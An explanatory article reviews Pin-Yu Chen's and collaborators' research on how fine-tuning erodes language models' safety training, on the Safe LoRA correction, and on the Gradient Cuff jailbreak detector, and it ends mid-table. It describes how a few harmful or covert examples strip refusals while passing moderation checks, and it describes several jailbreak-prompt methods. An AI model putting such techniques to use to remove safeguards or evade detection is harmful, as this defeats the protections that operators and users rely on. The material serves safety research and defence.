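# Pin-Yu Chen and IBM Research on large language model safety and fine-tuning risks

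## How fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training: the 2023 study

A large language model learns late in its training to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this, sometimes by accident. Pin-Yu Chen, a researcher at IBM, helped measure the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), a study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. In 2024 he co-authored work on two defences, one against the damage from further training and one against hostile prompts.

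The weights of a language model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what text it produces. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has not learned to refuse requests. They then train it on instructions with good answers and on human ratings of its output. Safety training, usually called safety alignment in papers, is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

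Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, for instance to make it summarize legal files in a house style. Each example has a system prompt $s$ (standing instructions), a user's message $u$ and a target answer $a$. Starting from weights $\theta$, the procedure looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

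The fine-tuning objective raises the probability of the target answers, but no term in it rewards the model for still refusing what it refused before. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to train.

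Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, and train it as they like. In hosted fine-tuning, customers upload data and the provider trains the model without releasing its weights. In both cases, the user may mean no harm (benign fine-tuning) or may want to remove the model's refusals (harmful fine-tuning). A jailbreak prompt, an input written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, gets around safety training without changing the weights.

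Before this research, Chen worked on adversarial robustness, the study of how deliberately altered inputs make neural networks fail. A 2018 conference biography, O'Reilly's *Pin-Yu Chen*, gives that as his field. He received his PhD from the University of Michigan in 2016 and is a principal research scientist at IBM, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's profile page, *Pin-Yu Chen*. The three main papers are more university collaborations than IBM projects. Chen is the only IBM author on the 2023 study, whose lead authors were at Princeton and Virginia Tech. He is also the only IBM author on *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a way to correct fine-tuned weights; its first author was at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan. He wrote *Gradient Cuff* (2024), on detecting jailbreak prompts, with Xiaomeng Hu and Tsung-Yi Ho of the Chinese University of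 Hong Kong.

### What the 2023 study did and found

Qi and colleagues tested Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had gone through repeated rounds of safety training, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was available only through OpenAI's hosted service. The only training setting OpenAI's customers could choose was the number of passes over the data. Both models are long out of date, and the figures below are from 2023.

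To measure the damage, the team collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policy prohibited, including malware, fraud and privacy violations. GPT-4 rated each answer against the policy and the request, from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it does everything the user asked). The harmfulness score is the average rating, and the harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers get a 5. Many other papers use a simpler measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Often a program detects refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases.

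To test whether one language model can grade another, four of the authors rated 400 answers by hand and compared their ratings with GPT-4's. The rank correlation was 0.84. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or harmless, but only 0.54 on the full five-point scale. GPT-4 is therefore decent at telling harmful answers from harmless ones but less reliable on the exact score, which is a mild worry for a measure that counts only answers scored 5.

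The table gives harmfulness rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content (highest rate) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
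| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the team kept the same before and after training.

Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply fully with almost nine in ten harmful requests. The model had more or less stopped refusing, not just memorized bad answers, since none of the test requests appeared in the training data. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". The model also kept most of its ability. After training on 100 harmful examples, it scored 7.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational skill, compared with 8.00 before.

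The ten examples without openly harmful content did about as much damage, and they are harder for a company that offers hosted fine-tuning to catch. The company can inspect what customers upload, but these examples contained no toxic or sensitive wording, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on three ordinary datasets: Alpaca, about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model; Dolly, about 15,000 records written by Databricks employees; and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. One pass over any of them raised the harmfulness rate of every model trained on it. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected categories. The cause may be catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, or a built-in tension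 between being helpful and being harmless, but the researchers' experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations, both of which they proposed.

Before training, the team removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly to imitate a user who takes no safety precautions. That is a fair scenario, but removing the examples probably made the data somewhat more damaging than the published versions.

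### How far the benign result generalizes

The jump from 1.8% to 88.8% after fine-tuning on harmful data is too large to depend on fine details of measurement. The effect of benign data is smaller and much more sensitive to how the experimenter trains and tests the model, as the 2023 study's appendices show.

The 16.1% rate for Llama-2 trained on Alpaca comes from the officially recommended settings. The rate rose to 46.4% when Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) and cut the batch size (the number of examples used in each step) from 128 to 16. Extra passes over the data made little difference, with rates of 16.7% after three passes and 13.0% after five. The choice of test mattered a great deal. The same Alpaca-trained Llama-2 had an attack success rate of only 5.2% on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, when responses were judged by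 checking for refusal keywords.

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that training settings affect how much safety a model loses during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 15.96%. After they searched over learning rates, batch sizes and related settings, the best version had a rate of 4.62% and a slightly better MT-Bench score. With Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%. Keeping a running average of the weights, so that the model stayed close to its starting point, reduced both rates to around 3%.

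Kim and colleagues propose that a model refuses harmful requests only while its weights stay within a narrow region, and that large, jerky training steps move the weights out of it. They call this region a "safety basin", a term from 2024 work that Chen co-authored. Some evidence supports this explanation. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights, the model stopped refusing at a noise level where its general performance was declining only slowly. The farther fine-tuning moved the weights, the more harmful requests the model answered.

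Kim and colleagues conclude that safety problems in fine-tuning "can largely be avoided" by good training practice. That seems too strong. The same kind of search for good settings lowered the attack success rate from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3, so both models still had failures. The 2023 study's Alpaca run had also already scored 5.2% on AdvBench, better than the 8.08% that Kim and colleagues reached with Alpaca after tuning. The comparison is rough, since the two teams may have used different system prompts and filtered the data differently. Still, it suggests that careless settings do not explain the original 16.1%. That run was careful by the later paper's standards, and its score was worse in the 2023 study because the 330 policy-based requests and the GPT-4 judge caught failures that AdvBench and a keyword search did not.

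Kim and colleagues show that the trainer partly controls the size of the effect, and that some ordinary data is harmless. Fine-tuning on samples of ORCA, another instruction dataset, left the attack success rate at 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. When they fine-tuned on the ten covert examples from the 2023 study, good training settings lowered the attack success rate from 45.77% to 0%. A company that runs hosted fine-tuning could impose such settings, but this wouldn't protect open-weight models, because an attacker can choose the settings.

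The measured damage can also depend on how long a model is fine-tuned. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four newer models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on five benign datasets. They tested the models with 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse over the first pass or two and then recovered. At the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, and only the smallest Llama was worse on average. Researchers who stopped after one pass, as Qi and colleagues did by default, would have measured more damage than those who trained until the model was best at its task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers.

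Some of the models also stopped making sense. Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, train a model to reply with a single letter or with true or false, and afterwards the Qwen models often answered harmful requests the same way. A reply such as "C" gives no harmful help, but Llama Guard 3, the judge model, marked many such replies as unsafe. For Qwen-3-8B, the measured share of harmful answers rose from 6.80% to 35.76% after training on ARC. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such increases largely to incoherent replies and an unreliable judge. A keyword search for refusals would also count these replies as harmful, because a single letter contains no refusal.

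This problem does not invalidate the 2023 result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think it is unlikely with Alpaca, whose answers are free text, and the GPT-4 judge gave a 5 only to answers that carried out the request. But readers should check whether someone looked at the answers behind any newer figure. The choice of requests can also reverse a finding. After training on grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

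Researchers in 2026 still treat safety damage from benign fine-tuning as a real effect that needs a remedy. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) links it to the model's weights gradually drifting in directions associated with danger, and scores each training example by how much it adds to the drift. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes a training method that limits how often safety gets worse, instead of penalizing average harm, the usual approach. The most defensible reading is that benign fine-tuning can weaken safety training, but the effect ranges from none to large depending on the model, data, settings and test.

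### Similarity between safety data and fine-tuning data

Chen's later work examines whether the similarity between the new data and the data used for safety training partly explains why fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens safety while fine-tuning on ORCA does not. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes this similarity as one factor in a theory of how much safety a model must give up to gain capability. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, including Chen, 2026) reports experiments that test its effect.

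Companies rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues gave a model safety training of their own. They started from the Llama-2 base models and taught them to follow instructions with 52,000 conversations. Into these they mixed safety data: up to 7,774 harmful prompts, each with the answer that Llama-2-7B-Chat gives. To compare datasets, they ran every example through a model without safety training and recorded its internal state at the last word of the answer, which yields a list of numbers for each example. The cosine of the angle between two such lists measures how similar the examples are. For each fine-tuning task they could then build one model on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task, one on the 5,000 least similar, and one on a random 5,000. (They repeated this with 1,000.)

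The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, as judged by a moderation model, after fine-tuning on the benign datasets Alpaca and SAMSum (chat messages with summaries). The paper calls this percentage a "harmfulness score", but the 2023 study's score runs from 1 to 5.

| Model and fine-tuning data | No safety data | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar | All 7,774 |
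|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 55.33% | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% | 32.33% |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 55.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% | 29.67% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 49.67% | 52.84% | 53.33% | 48.67% | 38.00% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 85.00% | 80.33% | 76.33% | 70.00% | 53.33% |

In every row, safety training held up better when its data was least similar to the fine-tuning data than when it was most similar. The widest gap was 10.33 percentage points, for the larger model with SAMSum, which matches the main figure in the abstract. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training is easier to overwrite when its examples cover a narrow range and resemble the later fine-tuning data. The pattern also held when they added either of two existing defences that mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

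The effect is modest, however, and has exceptions. When the fine-tuning data was openly harmful, the smaller model with 5,000 safety examples did slightly worse with the least similar set (69.67%) than with the most similar (67.00%). The paper gives too little attention to the last column of the table, which shows that using all the safety data beat every selection from it. For the smaller model, going from the least similar 5,000 examples to the full set helped more than going from the most similar to the least similar. The full set includes the similar examples, so leaving them out is a good idea only for a developer who has to work with a fixed number of examples.

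The ORCA result seems to conflict with this. Kim and colleagues compared their three fine-tuning datasets with a public safety dataset and found that ORCA, the harmless one, was the most similar. But the findings may not really conflict, because all the similarities were tiny (0.013 for ORCA on a scale that runs to 1), the measure was different, and Meta had not trained Llama-2 on that public dataset. Hsiung and colleagues controlled the safety data themselves, so their study is the better test of the idea, though similarity still doesn't explain most of the difference between Alpaca and ORCA.

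Hsiung and colleagues propose that providers of hosted fine-tuning keep several models trained on different safety data, compare a customer's upload with each model's safety data, and fine-tune the model with the least similar data. They also advise keeping safety data secret, since an attacker who has it could choose fine-tuning data that resembles it.

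## Safe LoRA: correcting a fine-tuned model's weights

Careful training settings and well-chosen safety data reduce the damage from fine-tuning, but they have to be in place before training starts. Safe LoRA corrects a model after it has been fine-tuned with LoRA. It finds the weight matrices where the update points away from the changes the developer made in safety training, and alters the update there. This requires no safety examples or further training, only the weights of the base model and the safety-trained model, and developers of open-weight models often publish both.

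### How the correction works

For each weight matrix that LoRA has changed, Hsu and colleagues first compute the alignment matrix, which is the safety-trained model's weights minus the base model's:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

$V$ contains all the changes the developer's later training made to that matrix, so it reflects learning to follow instructions as well as learning to refuse. The method assumes that the directions in $V$ still define a part of weight space connected with safety.

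The second step is to multiply the LoRA update $\Delta W$ by a matrix built from $V$:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

Here $\|V\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of $V$. The third step is to measure the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and $C\Delta W$, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\ C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|C\Delta W\|_F}$$

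If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, $C\Delta W$ replaces $\Delta W$. Otherwise the update stays as it was.

Suppose $V$ and $\Delta W$ were pairs of numbers, with $V = (3, 4)$ and $\Delta W = (1, -0.6)$. The part of $\Delta W$ that lies along $V$ is $(0.072, 0.096)$, and the cosine similarity is about 0.10. This is below a threshold of 0.35, so that part replaces the whole update. If $\Delta W$ were $(1, 0)$, the similarity would be 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the whole update would stay, including the part that does not lie along $V$.

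This example uses the exact projection, $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, rather than its faster substitute $C$. $C$ would give $(0.36, 0.48)$, which has the right direction but is five times too long, because $C$ divides by the length of $V$ instead of its square. Hsu and colleagues justify $C$ by its speed, because it took 0.0086 seconds to compute, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact projection. That is a weak reason, since even if 2.17 seconds is the time for one matrix, all of Llama-2-7B would take under two and a half minutes.

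There is a better reason to avoid the exact formula, which is that it changes nothing when $V$ is square and invertible:

$$V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top = VV^{-1}(V^\top)^{-1}V^\top = I$$

The matrices that Hsu and colleagues corrected in Llama-2-7B are square, 4,096 by 4,096, and the difference between two such trained matrices is almost certainly invertible. The exact projection should then be the identity, so every similarity should equal 1 and the method should leave the model unchanged. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that after training on 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness score was 1.18 with the exact version and 4.66 without correction. They do not discuss the invertible case. Rounding error is one possible explanation, since inverting $V^\top V$ at this size is prone to numerical error and the computed projection could be far from the identity.

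$C$ does have an effect when $V$ is invertible, but it is not a projection. It multiplies the update along each principal direction of $V$ by $\sigma^2/\|V\|_F$, where $\sigma$ is the size of $V$ in that direction. For an $n$ by $n$ matrix, these multipliers average $\|V\|_F/n$, which is also the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a weight in the base model and the same weight in the safety-trained model, a small fraction of 1. So $C$ shrinks most of the update to almost nothing and, at best, preserves it in the few directions where $V$ is largest. Correcting a matrix is therefore probably close to undoing its fine-tuning.

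### What Hsu and colleagues found

The table gives attack success rates on the harmful requests from the 2023 study, with refusals detected by keyword search. Quality is the MT-Bench score for the first two kinds of data. For dialogue summaries it is Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Attack success: LoRA → Safe LoRA | Quality: LoRA → Safe LoRA |
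|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 95.76% → 3.03% | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 86.67% → 6.67% | 5.06 → 5.62 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries plus harmful examples | 45.45% → 8.79% | 50.66% → 49.79% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 94.85% → 6.36% | 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries plus harmful examples | 20.61% → 10.30% | 49.37% → 49.04% |
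| Gemma | Summaries plus harmful examples | 93.33% → 32.42% | 49.95% → 46.49% |

The first row shows the most dramatic result but is the least informative, because discarding the fine-tuning would have achieved as much. For purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues corrected every matrix that LoRA had changed, without applying a threshold. The resulting model was almost indistinguishable from the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had the same attack success rate of 3.03% and an MT-Bench score of 6.31.

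The dialogue summaries are a fairer test because the fine-tuning taught the model a useful skill. Hsu and colleagues mixed 1,000 summaries with 100 harmful examples. With a threshold of 0.35, they corrected only seven of the 64 matrices that LoRA had changed, or about 11%. The attack success rate fell by more than 36 percentage points, while Rouge-1 fell by only 0.87 points. Before fine-tuning, the model's Rouge-1 was only 34%. When the training data contained no harmful examples, the correction still lowered the attack success rate from 9.70% to 3.94% without hurting the summaries.

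The Alpaca result is also good, with Safe LoRA lowering the average harmfulness score from 2.25 to 1.09 out of 5. But the low starting score shows that the 86.67% figure, which comes from the keyword search, overstates the original problem. The team had also trained with very small batches, which may have added to the damage. They left Alpaca out of the Llama-3 tests because it raised the attack success rate by only about 3% at a suitable learning rate.

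Llama-3 needed more correction on the mixed data, about 35% of its matrices, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to weaker safety training in the original model. SafeInstr, a simpler defence that adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data, did slightly better than Safe LoRA there, reducing the attack success rate to 8.48% with nearly the same summary quality. On the purely harmful data, it beat Safe LoRA on both attack success rate (3.64%) and MT-Bench score (5.82).

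SafeInstr failed badly on Alpaca, with an attack success rate of 80% for Llama-2, but the comparison was unfair. Hsu and colleagues used ten safety examples in every experiment, and Alpaca has about 50,000 records. The original work on SafeInstr added around 3%, which would be about 1,500 examples for Alpaca. The result shows little more than that ten examples are too few for a dataset of that size.

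Another difficulty is choosing how much to correct. When Hsu and colleagues raised the harmful share of the summary data from 10% to 30% and then 50%, Safe LoRA kept the attack success rate between 8.79% and 12%, but they corrected more matrices each time (7, 18 and then 34). A provider of hosted fine-tuning doesn't know how much of a customer's data is harmful, so it would have to find a suitable threshold by testing the model's safety and task performance, which requires data even though the correction itself doesn't.

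In the same experiment, the attack success rate was 18.18% with 10% harmful data and no correction. An almost identical mixture gave 45.45% in the main experiment, and the paper does not explain the gap. This difference suggests that single figures should be treated with some caution.

### Does the alignment matrix isolate safety?

The main objection to Safe LoRA is that $V$ may have no special connection with safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used singular value decomposition to split $V$ into principal directions, ranked by how much of $V$ each accounts for. They then fine-tuned one copy of each safety-trained model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update along the top-ranked directions.

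If those directions were specific to safety, this should remove the harmful learning and keep the useful learning. For comparison, the team kept the same number of directions chosen at random from $V$ or taken from a random matrix. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with half of the directions kept. Accuracy was measured on the copy trained on mathematics, and harmfulness on the copy trained on harmful examples.

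| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None (safety-trained model) | 20% | 1.74 |
| Top half of the directions in $V$ | 26% | 2.61 |
| Random half of the directions in $V$ | 25% | 2.09 |
| Half of the directions in a random matrix | 25% | 2.15 |
| Whole update | 30% | 3.41 |

The top half of $V$ kept 60% of the gain in mathematics and 52% of the rise in harmfulness. A random half of $V$ kept 50% of the gain but only 21% of the rise in harmfulness. For this model, the directions that should have been safest were therefore less safe than random ones. The differences were smaller in some of the other models. The random choices kept an equal share of the update's squared size, so the top directions did not have a larger effect because they held more of the update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions of $V$ are those in which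 any update strongly affects behaviour, good or bad.

They also tried the reverse, fine-tuning on mathematics with 20% harmful data and then removing the part of the update along the top directions. Accuracy and harmfulness fell together. They then compared the main directions of the different updates. If a separate safety region existed, the harmful fine-tuning update and $V$ should overlap the most, since harmful fine-tuning removes safety and $V$ added it. That pair did not have the strongest overlap in any layer of any model.

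The removal test has little bearing on Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update that lies along $V$ and discards the rest. The first test is much closer to what Safe LoRA does, but Ponkshe and colleagues projected the update in every layer, while Safe LoRA alters only the matrices with low similarity. They also repeated their tests on ten individual layers of one small Qwen model and found none where safety separated from general learning. But they didn't test selecting a group of matrices by similarity, and they never ran Safe LoRA itself.

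So the objection undermines the explanation for Safe LoRA more than its measured results. If $V$ does not isolate safety, the method must work for some other reason. Based on the arithmetic of $C$, it may work because it nearly cancels the fine-tuning in a few matrices where the update did the most damage. This would fit the finding by Kim and colleagues that models stay safer when their weights stay close to the starting point. A simple experiment could check this by setting the update to zero in the same seven matrices and testing whether the model is as safe and as good at summaries as it is with Safe LoRA. If it is, $V$ matters only for choosing which matrices to reset. Hsu and colleagues report no such comparison.

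### An independent comparison

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on the same four Llama and Qwen models and four benign tasks with checkable answers from their work on measurement. For ordinary LoRA, they selected the version of each model with the highest task accuracy, and for Safe LoRA, both the most accurate version and the safest one. The table shows results for the two larger models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and science questions. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful requests whose answers Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe.

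| Model and task | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.46% / 6.93% | 67.78% / 3.18% | 49.73% / 2.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.07% / 3.62% | 69.93% / 6.72% | 67.73% / 3.29% |
| Qwen-3-8B, mathematics | 76.80% / 7.03% | 81.58% / 5.86% | 70.96% / 5.11% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.73% / 5.71% | 75.93% / 9.74% | 67.80% / 6.57% |

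With the most accurate Safe LoRA versions on mathematics, the Llama model became safer but lost less than one point of accuracy, and the Qwen model became both safer and more accurate. On science, both models became less accurate and less safe. Across all 16 combinations of model and task, the most accurate Safe LoRA version gave fewer unsafe answers than ordinary LoRA in 11 and more in 5. The two largest improvements were for Qwen models trained to answer with a single letter, where the judge had wrongly labeled incoherent replies as unsafe, so some of that gain probably came from restoring coherence.

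The safest Safe LoRA versions were safer than ordinary LoRA in 15 of the 16 combinations, but the comparison favours Safe LoRA because Vishnubhotla and colleagues selected its versions for low harmfulness and the LoRA versions for accuracy. Selecting the LoRA versions for safety might have narrowed the gap.

These results are much weaker than the original ones, partly because benign fine-tuning had done little damage. A company with good reason to expect harmful data might still find Safe LoRA worthwhile. A company using ordinary data should test the corrected model on its own task before deploying it, since the correction can lower accuracy by several points and occasionally makes safety worse.

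### A theory of the cost in capability

In their theory of the trade-off between safety and capability, Chen and colleagues analyse two strategies and define two gaps. The safety gap, $G_s$, is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss any model could reach on that data. The capability gap, $G_f$, is the same difference for the fine-tuning task.

In the first, the developer adds safety data to the fine-tuning data and gives it a weight $\lambda$. The original safety data may be unavailable, so the developer uses a substitute. The safety gap is then at most a term of order $1/\lambda$, plus terms that grow as the prompts and answers in the substitute differ from the originals. The capability gap satisfies

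$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum runs over prompts $x$ that can occur in both the safety data and the task data. $\hat{D}(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in the safety data, and the divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much the safety data's answers, $\hat{\mu}(x)$, differ from the task's answers, $\mu_f(x)$. Capability suffers only where the two datasets give different answers to the same prompt. If they share no prompts, the bound is zero and safety doesn't reduce capability. This is a bit optimistic, since the proof assumes a model flexible enough to give the task's answers on task prompts and the safety answers everywhere else.

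The second strategy uses no safety data and keeps the new weights $\theta$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the safety-trained weights $\theta_s$. Safe LoRA is closer to this one, although it alters the weights after training instead of restricting them during it. The bounds are

$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_s) + L\epsilon, \qquad G_f(\theta) \le G_f(\theta_s) - \frac{\|g\|^2}{2L'}$$

$L$ limits how fast the safety loss can change near $\theta_s$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ gives a stronger safety guarantee. In the capability bound, $g$ is the slope of the task loss at $\theta_s$, and $L'$ limits how quickly that slope changes. If the slope is steep, the model can learn a lot from a small change in its weights. But this bound cannot hold for every $\epsilon$, because with $\epsilon = 0$ the weights cannot move and the task loss cannot improve. The gain in the bound requires a step of length $\|g\|/L'$,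 so $\epsilon$ has to be at least that large, a condition missing from the theorem as stated in 2025.

All four results are upper bounds, so they limit how bad the losses can be. The word "fundamental" in the paper's title suggests that a developer must lose capability to keep safety, but proving that would require lower bounds.

The experiments show a trade-off between preserving performance on the safety training data and learning from new data. Chen and colleagues first trained the Llama-2-7B base model on the ORCA instruction data and treated that as its safety training. As the theory predicts, a substitute dataset preserved performance on ORCA better when its answers came from GPT-4, as ORCA's do, than when they came from an older model. Fine-tuning on code, whose prompts have little in common with ORCA's, sacrificed the least capability. Keeping the weights close to their starting point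 preserved performance on ORCA well but limited what the model could learn. In every case the team measured loss, meaning how well the model predicted the answers in a dataset. A model with a low loss on ORCA still writes ORCA-like answers, but may not refuse harmful requests such as writing malware.

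## Gradient Cuff: detecting jailbreak prompts

Hu, Chen and Ho designed Gradient Cuff to catch jailbreak prompts. It screens each prompt while the model is in use, without changing the model's weights. It checks how often the model refuses the prompt and how much that rate changes after small random shifts to the prompt. The operator has to run the check, so it doesn't protect a copy of the model that someone else has downloaded.

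### The two steps

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful prompt on one try and answer it on the next. *Gradient Cuff* turns this variation into a measurement. The operator has the model answer a prompt $x$ several times, $N$ in all, and searches each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". If $Y_i$ is 1 when the $i$-th answer is a refusal and 0 when it isn't, the refusal loss is

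$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

Despite the name, a high refusal loss means that the model rarely refuses. The first step rejects the prompt if the loss is below 0.5, which means that the model refused more than half the time. An effective jailbreak prompt will usually pass this step.

The second step estimates how steeply the loss changes around the prompt. A model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient Cuff draws a random vector $u_i$, multiplies it by a small number $\mu$, adds the result to the embedding of every token in the prompt, and samples $N$ new answers. After $P$ such shifts, the estimated gradient is

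$$g(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{f(e(x) \oplus \mu u_i) - f(e(x))}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Here $e(x)$ stands for the prompt's embeddings, and $\oplus$ means adding the same vector to each of them. If the length of $g(x)$ is above a threshold, Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt. (The published formula has no $1/P$, but the gradient sizes in the paper fit an average, not a sum.)

The main experiments used $N = 10$ and $\mu = 0.02$. Suppose the model refuses a prompt in four of ten answers. The loss is then 0.6, so the prompt passes the first step. If a shift lowers the loss to 0.4, the slope in that direction is $(0.4 - 0.6)/0.02 = -10$. With ten answers, the loss can only change in steps of 0.1, so the smallest nonzero slope is 5 in magnitude.

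The operator sets the threshold by running the method on harmless prompts and choosing a value at which the two steps together reject no more than a set share of them (5% in the main experiments). This gave a threshold of about 429 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 131 for Vicuna-7B, a chatbot that other developers fine-tuned from Llama-2 and that refuses less reliably. Both models have embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a random vector has a length of about 64. With ten shifts, the length of $g(x)$ is roughly 20 times the typical slope. If all ten shifts in the example had a slope of −10, the length would be about 200, so Gradient Cuff would reject the prompt on Vicuna and accept it on Llama-2.

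Vicuna's threshold is low enough that a prompt can be rejected by chance. It corresponds to a typical change in the loss of 0.13, or little more than one answer in ten. If the model refuses a prompt 20% of the time however the embeddings are shifted, the true slope is zero, but two samples of ten answers would still typically differ by about 0.18, which is enough for a rejection. On Vicuna, the second step therefore probably catches some prompts just because the model occasionally refuses them. Occasional refusals could still be a useful warning sign, since models seldom refuse harmless prompts. Llama-2's threshold corresponds to a change of about 0.42, which chance alone would rarely produce.

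### Why jailbreak prompts lie on steeper ground

A harmless prompt contains nothing for the model to refuse, even after a slight shift, so the loss stays close to 1. A jailbreak prompt combines a request that the model would normally refuse with wording that prevents the refusal. A small shift can make that wording ineffective, and the model then refuses the request.

Chen (2025), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, plotted the average loss around 100 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreak prompts on Vicuna. The loss was flat and close to 1 around the harmless prompts, but around the jailbreak prompts it peaked at the original prompt and fell quickly as the shifts grew. All the jailbreak prompts came from one attack, which uses an automated search to find a suffix for the request. Such suffixes are probably among the most fragile jailbreaks, because the search fits them closely to the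 model. On Llama-2, the median gradient for this attack was 1,013, almost exactly what the formula gives when the model never refuses the original prompt and always refuses the ten shifted versions.

Gradient Cuff has to estimate the gradient because it searches sampled text for phrases, and that search has no exact gradient. Chen had worked on this kind of estimation years earlier, for attacks. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) attacked image classifiers using only the input images and the output confidence scores. It moved a pixel value slightly up and down, compared the scores, and calculated a slope from the difference. Following these slopes could produce barely visible changes that made the classifier mislabel the image. For one large classifier, whose images had 268,203 values, a full gradient would have needed 536,406 evaluations, so the team updated small batches of values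 instead. Gradient Cuff needs only a rough estimate of the gradient's size, so ten random directions are enough.

### Results on six types of jailbreak prompt

Hu, Chen and Ho applied six jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They count a prompt as detected if either step rejects it or the model refuses in its final answer, so Vicuna has a detection rate of 23.3% even with no defence. The table compares Gradient Cuff with Llama Guard 2, a separate model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

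| Type of jailbreak prompt | Llama-2: Gradient Cuff | Llama-2: Llama Guard | Vicuna: Gradient Cuff | Vicuna: Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix from automated search | 98.8% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 73.0% |
| Fluent text from a genetic algorithm | 84.2% | 96.0% | 49.2% | 83.0% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 77.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% | 73.0% |
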